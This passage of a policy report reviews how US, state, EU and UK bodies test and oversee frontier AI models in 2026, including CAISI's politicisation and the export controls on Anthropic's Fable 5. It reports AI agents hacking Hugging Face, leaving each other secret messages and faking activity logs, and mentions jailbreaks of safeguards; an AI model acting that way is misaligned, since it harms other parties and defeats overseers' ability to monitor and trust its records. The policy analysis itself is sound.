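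Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute considers the same arrangements too coercive. He called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He argues that companies can't really refuse a request from a government with large, loosely defined powers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes a similar point from a different political position, warning that secret criteria make it easier for the administration to intervene against particular companies.

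The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives this view some support. In May, sources at the leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps". After the export controls on Anthropic in June, OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Forlini reports both cases, which came before officials had finished writing the review framework.

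Some companies might have cooperated anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the US institute access to models since 2024, when nobody was threatening them with export controls, and they benefit when government testers find flaws. If companies share their models whether or not they are threatened, we can't infer their motive from their cooperation. Still, after June every developer knew that the government could take a flagship product off the market, and that probably had some effect.

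The two views are easier to reconcile given that officials push for some commitments much more than others. Officials have leverage when they want something specific from a company, such as early access to a model that might help hackers, and can quickly tell whether they have got it. They have shown much less interest in getting companies to publish test results, secure their weights to a stated standard or accept findings the companies dislike. Companies therefore face little pressure to keep those promises and no penalty for breaking them. The voluntary system may be close to compulsory only for the White House's priorities at the time, and otherwise close to optional.

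Pressure also works better on products than on research. Blocking a model's sale hurts a company that was about to sell it, but has no effect on a model the company intends to keep internal, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Officials could threaten the company's other products instead, but they would first have to know that the internal model existed.

Informal pressure leaves companies with more uncertainty than a law would. A company can read a statute, plan for it and challenge decisions made under it in court. Under the present framework, it has to guess what officials want based on a document it saw once, and what they want may change with the people in the White House. For this reason, some people who dislike regulation, including Thierer, object to the current arrangements almost as strongly as people who want more regulation do.

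A middle course is to let companies write their own promises and then hold them to what they wrote. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But companies might respond by promising less, and a framework full of phrases like "will aim to" would be hard to violate.

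If a leading developer openly refused to submit a covered model, the government's response would show how voluntary the federal system is. The sceptics would be right about the framework if the company released the model on schedule and nothing happened. Thierer would be right if officials turned to export controls. But the threshold is classified and the framework is secret, so a quiet refusal might never become public.

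## Do state, European and British institutions fill the gaps in the US federal system?

One answer to complaints about America's voluntary federal system is that some states and the European Union have already passed binding laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they built them. American developers want to sell in all these places, so the laws could in principle make up for much of what Congress hasn't done.

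| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500m | Same | Generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
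| Outside testing required? | No | No | Usually, for companies that sign the Code |
| Who checks? | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
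| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes; the Commission's power to fine dates from August 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, while California could fine it $1 million for each violation.

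### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the danger, and how they protect the model from theft. This turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but only while the commitment remains in the company's framework. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

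SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. A company's framework has to describe its approach to using third parties, and its report on each new model has to give "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had dropped that requirement by September 2025, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

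The law applies to models that are never released, which testing before release misses. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of SB 53

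OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. It usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

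Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the clause on deception makes it less obvious. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The test they were taking measures hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The case therefore depends on whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a reasonable official could have decided that it did. If a reporting law leaves any doubt about whether an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company must be reported, legislators should rewrite the definition.

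At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack, which may reveal more.

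State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can know how officials would have applied the bill. But a yearly audit would at least have given an outsider a routine reason to ask which activities OpenAI was monitoring.

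### Publishing a framework and proving compliance

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer and published in November, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and having government bodies verify what the companies claim.

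Ziosi and colleagues write that, in the year since the law passed, risks that were once hypothetical have been documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and the researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

California's SB 53 relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to test a model, inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a summary. The attorney general can sue, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's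 *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law's accountability provisions as "vague" because the law does not require independent audits.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model with its safeguards off. Anyone can read the promise on the company's website, and later a summary of the results. But they would need contracts and test logs that the company doesn't have to publish to check whether the biologists had the unprotected model, and for how long.

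SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report serious dangers. But a false statement isn't a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can be honestly wrong about its own safeguards. Companies can also redact documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests how much such omissions can matter, since the examples missing from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker.

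Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The incident rules are probably the easiest of these to improve, because a better definition would fix much of the problem. Verification also needs qualified people, who are scarce, and the state is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it would be checking. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

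California may soon go further. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for advice on independent verification of companies' frameworks and on a wider definition of reportable incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, which would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also include an emergency power to shut models down.

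These recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). But California bills usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted for it to take effect sooner.

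### What New York adds

New York's law is similar to California's, partly because legislators amended it for that purpose in March 2026. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

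New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that the two states otherwise use the same reporting criteria, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in New York too.

New York's more useful additions are a dedicated office that can write regulations and a requirement that large developers share the cost of administering the law. The office may be able to clarify vague duties without a new statute, and the developers' contributions should make it less exposed to the annual budget fights that CAISI faces. The office still won't have a mandate to test models. The law also omits SB 53's whistleblower protections, a real loss because enforcement depends so much on tips.

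AEI's report defends disclosure laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This fits the experience of UK AISI, whose cyber tests became too easy for new models within months. A benchmark written into law in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But a law could require a qualified outsider to test each model and let the evaluator choose the test.

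### What the European Union can demand

The EU has gone furthest towards what CAISI's critics want. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

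The Code of Practice explains in detail how a company can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the Act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories must generally have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them internally. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few people can do this work.

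The AI Office has powers that CAISI lacks. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so it's too early to judge how willing the Commission will be to use them against a large American company.

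European law doesn't require approval before release, however. A developer must do its assessment and give the AI Office its safety documents, but it can then launch the model without waiting for an answer. The Act's preamble exempts some models that companies use only internally, but not models with systemic risk.

Americans benefit from European checks to the extent that companies sell the same model everywhere. A flaw that a developer fixes for the AI Office will usually be fixed in the United States as well. But a company can also launch a model in the United States first, in which case Americans would be using it before the European requirements applied. The rules also differ in scope, since the European threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions may look small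 but have often obstructed legislation.

### Influence without legal powers in Britain

UK AISI can't compel a developer to do anything. It can ask for a model, test it and tell the company and ministers what it found. If the company refuses to hand over the model, allows too little time for testing or ignores a vulnerability, the institute has no legal remedy.

The institute has influence anyway, mainly because other parts of the British government use its work. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. That appointment and the institute's links to Downing Street and the National Cyber Security Centre give its staff a direct route to people with formal authority. CAISI also has skilled testers, but they have no comparable route.

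Influence over officials doesn't guarantee access to models, though. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 but later let UK AISI test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, although the institute's powers hadn't changed.

Britain has debated for years whether to give AI testing a firmer legal basis. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from government. By 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was defending the voluntary system, though he declined to rule out a law.

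The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is the obvious argument for a statute, since a legal right of access would matter most when a company didn't want to be tested. But a statute could weaken the cooperation that much of UK AISI's best work has depended on. Developers have given the institute versions with weaker safeguards and let it retest their fixes, and a company compelled to give access might hand over only what the law required. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked the rules could delay its launch in Britain. A narrow right to a minimum period of testing, with no power to block a release, would probably preserve most of the goodwill, and it would have settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1 in the institute's favour.

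### Could British tests replace American ones?

State, European and British institutions could fill the gaps for many technical questions. A universal jailbreak found in the UK would also work in the US, and UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have an agreement to share research and model testing. If UK AISI has already spent weeks attacking a model's safeguards, CAISI could check the main results and spend its own time on something else.

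Classified work is much harder to hand over. The US government uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models, and British testers can't apply it unless the Americans share it. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Britain has shared nuclear weapons secrets with the US under a treaty since 1958, so it is probably the ally best placed to take part in such work, though it would do so on American terms.

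The US government can also interrupt British access to a model. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it barred use by "foreign nationals", which presumably included most of UK AISI's staff. Unless officials made an exception, the order would have shut out the world's best-funded government testers just when the US government was most worried about the model.

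Even with full access, UK AISI would choose its tests with British ministers and British infrastructure in mind. American officials would have no say over its budget or priorities, and little recourse if it stopped testing something they needed. Its work is therefore valuable to the US as a second opinion, but relying on it alone would be risky.

### A worldwide product and national testers

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) can agree on methods and share findings. But the network can't require developers to submit to tests or governments to act on the results. China, which produces most of the leading open-weight models, isn't a member.

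Having several national testing bodies can be useful because different teams try different attacks, so one may find a flaw that another missed. It is harder for countries to agree on what to do about a dangerous model, because each government needs someone who can speak for it.

Asia Society, a think tank and cultural organisation, finds that neither the United States nor China has a body with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to regulate them. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government but can't regulate. China has a network of technical experts, known as CnAISDA, but has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate frontier risks.

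The US and China held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as their only concrete agreement on AI to date. The Geneva channel didn't outlast the change of administration in Washington, mainly because, according to Asia Society, it relied on generalist diplomats and White House staff. A new dialogue came out of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, though at first only Beijing announced it as a formal outcome.

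Asia Society may put too much weight on organisation. Two well-designed agencies would still have to decide how much to reveal about their countries' best models, and each would worry about helping a rival. But Asia Society's suggestion to start with narrow technical exchanges is sensible. It thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest topic, since neither government wants such weapons to spread to third parties. The most experienced American testers on nuclear risks work at the Energy Department and its laboratories, not at CAISI.

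## Can a government testing body stay independent of politics?

No statute sets out what CAISI must do. It sits inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president. An administration can therefore replace CAISI's director or stop its reports without asking Congress. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced the director and is said to have stopped much of CAISI's reporting.

### CAISI's year

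Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and lost the job that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said the White House forced Burns out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead, and a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

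It's reasonable to worry about a director who comes from a company the office tests. But Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, and the office would struggle to find staff if it rejected everyone who had worked for a developer. Hostility to Anthropic is the more likely explanation, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, six days after publishing it. The link first showed a page-not-found error and later led to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Removing the announcement doesn't cancel the agreements, and without an explanation it's hard to tell whether anything else changed.

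On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

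CAISI is still publishing some research, although the Associated Press story on ABC News describes it as having stopped. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. The list has no reports on American models since June, but CAISI rarely published those before then either. The one clear example is a joint test with the British institute from the Biden years. The pause probably matters most for reports that CAISI might otherwise have started to publish as American models became more dangerous.

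Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the administration's cybersecurity work but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", since outside researchers and companies use the findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that even CAISI's reports on Chinese models had reportedly stopped covering propaganda and censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the administration itself had told CAISI to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording gives officials plenty of discretion, but if the press reports are right, the omission is the closest thing to a muted finding in CAISI's public record.

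Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. Khanna's letter mentions reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence is much weaker for Fall.

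The last change was in who CAISI's leaders report to. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. All of these sources were anonymous.

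The White House may have been helping to run CAISI for much longer. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job. Budd's June letter fits this account, since he addressed it to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick.

### How the government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5

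Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day the Journal reported the pause. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The company said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

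Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

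On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all of them. According to Herrera and Nolan, this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited a frontier model's release.

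The jailbreak seems to have been minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

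Officials saw a different risk, that a small hole in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself had described the model behind Fable as better at hacking than almost any human expert. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic publicly replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer, so requiring it would stop almost every release.

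The NSA also had an older worry about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get the model, and later added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that's right, Amazon's report was the occasion for a step that some officials already wanted.

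### What CAISI contributed

CAISI's tests of the model apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Trump's adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models had already been offline for three days.

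Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described a more orderly process to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the government had evaluated the risks and, when pressed on who had done the analysis, pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that no other departments had conducted a review, because the type of letter Lutnick sent doesn't require one.

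Both accounts could be true. CAISI could have measured what the model could do, and political officials could then have decided, without asking CAISI, that those capabilities were too dangerous. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The directive went against the judgment of the government's own testers if CAISI held that view of the original safeguards before 12 June, but not if it reached the view afterwards. A dated report from CAISI would settle this, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of what the testers thought.

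Access came back in stages. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic, which trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

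Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for testing. This would help the evaluators a good deal, though their own findings seem to have had little to do with Anthropic's promises.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The administration had a documented quarrel with Anthropic, which wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or for controlling autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. Sacks had earlier called Anthropic "woke". Nobody has shown that the quarrel caused the June directive.

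Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, suggests that politics may have influenced the order on Fable 5. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak. The claim of similar abilities is weak because it relies on a comparison of the models' programming abilities, while the government was worried about hacking. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set.

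But the US government's response to GPT-5.5 partly answers Sexton's question. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model that was more serious than the one Amazon reported, and the government imposed no export controls. The two cases differ in important ways, though, because OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and officials considered the underlying model less dangerous.

GPT-5.6 is the better comparison, and it is evidence against simple favouritism. The administration also delayed that model before approving it, which fits the official's statement to Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to delay its main rival.

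Officials still treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay a launch, which was a private inconvenience, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product from its customers within hours. Timing explains some of the difference, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could clear its model before launch. Officials may have been sincerely worried about Fable and also quicker to assume the worst about a company they disliked. CAISI had only a marginal role in both decisions, so neither company could cite a published technical judgement that applied to both companies.

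### What closeness to the White House could do

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. The June case suggests that political pressure could also work against a company. A White House might want an alarming report on a model if it disliked the developer, or a reassuring one if it wanted the product launched. No altered finding is publicly known, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the results for American models are unpublished.

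Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. Distance didn't stop CAISI from losing a director and its freedom to publish in 2026, and it had little say when the president's advisers decided what to do about Fable. British testers have gained influence partly through their links to Downing Street.

But UK AISI publishes much of its work, so if ministers misrepresented a result, others could often tell. The arrangement at CAISI brings testers closer to political decision-makers without the check that publication provides. It also takes three senior people out of an office of about 30 that already lacks a permanent director. Those three may well win arguments that Fall couldn't, but their advice will be harder for anyone outside the White House to see.

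### Writing CAISI into law, or moving it

Transformer says the AI Security and Innovation Act would help insulate CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, because it would write the office's duties into law. The Act would certainly make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would have done less to prevent the events of 2026, because an administration can dismiss a director or hold back a report while the office carries on with its legal duties. Congress could also require a published summary of every evaluation, with sensitive details removed, and an explanation for any dismissal of a director. These requirements would make interference easier to notice, though a determined White House could still interfere.

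Lawmakers are considering whether to move CAISI out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would do so but keep it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act asks only for a study of moving it to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have also discussed the Departments of Energy, State and War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and its officials may not want to hear that a valuable product is unsafe.

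That is a real conflict of interest, but the president's appointees run all of these departments, so a move wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House. The Pentagon would be an especially awkward choice while it is in a dispute with one of the companies CAISI tests. The Energy Department looks like the best alternative because it has supercomputers and long experience of secret technical work, and its nuclear specialists already test Anthropic's models. But by leaving NIST, CAISI could lose some of the benefit of that agency's reputation for neutral measurement, which may be part of why companies agreed to work with it.

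Sexton warns that the risk of political interference would grow if CAISI gained the authority to decide on model releases, and considers licensed private auditors as one way to make those decisions more independent of the White House.

### A check on the NSA's label

Developers can decline the review under the June executive order, but they can't decline the NSA's label of "covered frontier model," as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, points out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). They also can't see the classified benchmark behind the label or contest the result.

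Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes an outside check in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside has the position and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark contained a faulty task that made a model look better at hacking than it is, the people who built the benchmark would judge the result, and the developer would never see the task. The same secrecy would make it hard to tell whether officials had applied the threshold differently to two companies.

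The order shares the job of writing the standard a little more widely than Liu suggests. As published in the Federal Register, it has the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security work with the NSA on the benchmark and the threshold. But neither department has the job of checking the NSA's individual decisions afterwards.

Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to give independent technical assessments of models, while federal agencies would still make the final decisions. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that universities or non-profits run under long-term government contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted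 partners" who get early access to covered models, so that others can judge whether the government chose them fairly.

Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. The time may be harder to manage, because a two-week assessment would use up nearly half of the government's 30 days with a model unless the centre and the NSA worked in parallel.

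The plan would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The centres Liu names are independent of the AI companies, but they already work with the agencies whose judgement they would check, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The plan also wouldn't have affected the June directive, because Lutnick used export controls rather than the covered-model process. Kessler has since reminded companies that his bureau still has those "tools at our disposal".

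An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would put a centre of this kind at the Commerce Department, where its work would include advising on export controls. Had it existed, Lutnick's staff could have asked it for an outside technical opinion before they sent the letter.

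## What is the case against building more testing institutions?

The June directive against Anthropic can also be used to argue against a stronger testing agency. If officials could take a product off the market within hours without an AI statute, an agency with formal powers might do so more often. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that giving any government body the power to clear models for release would bring politicisation, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

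Still, Londoño thinks the present arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, because a formal regime would at least have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House. Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute limited to significant risks.

The general case against expansion is that a new testing body helps only when a model is dangerous, the developer and existing testers have missed or ignored the danger, and the new body catches it. But every review imposes a burden. If dangerous cases are rare and the tests are unreliable, the total burden could easily outweigh the benefits.

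### The companies already cooperate

In the week of CAISI's May agreements, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals" because the leading developers had already agreed to be tested. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner made a similar argument and added that a licensing system would harm the industry.

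But a company is probably most tempted to refuse testing when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result, so even if companies usually cooperate, some of the models that most need testing could be left out.

It is also doubtful that the American system is fully voluntary. According to Lawfare, Sacks phoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing in May and "derailed" the first version of the executive order, partly over concerns that voluntary review could become licensing. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that when Trump signed the revised order in June, Sacks praised it because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was arguing that licensing already existed in practice, citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees.

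Some of the companies seem to have lost patience too. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that AI executives who had funded Trump's deregulation push now wanted a formal framework.

### The science is too young to write into law

In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the company gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure a model, set a threshold or qualify as an assessor. "Most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built," it concluded.

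A law passed too early could do harm. If it named particular tests, developers would train their models to pass them, and models that passed would gain an unearned reputation for safety.

A law that let evaluators choose the tests would avoid this. The problem also isn't a reason to keep CAISI small, because AI testing is a young science and needs people to work on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that even a government that mainly wants to win the AI race needs breakthroughs in testing. Someone could consistently support IFP's proposed $84 million for CAISI and oppose giving the agency any power over releases.

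### Delay

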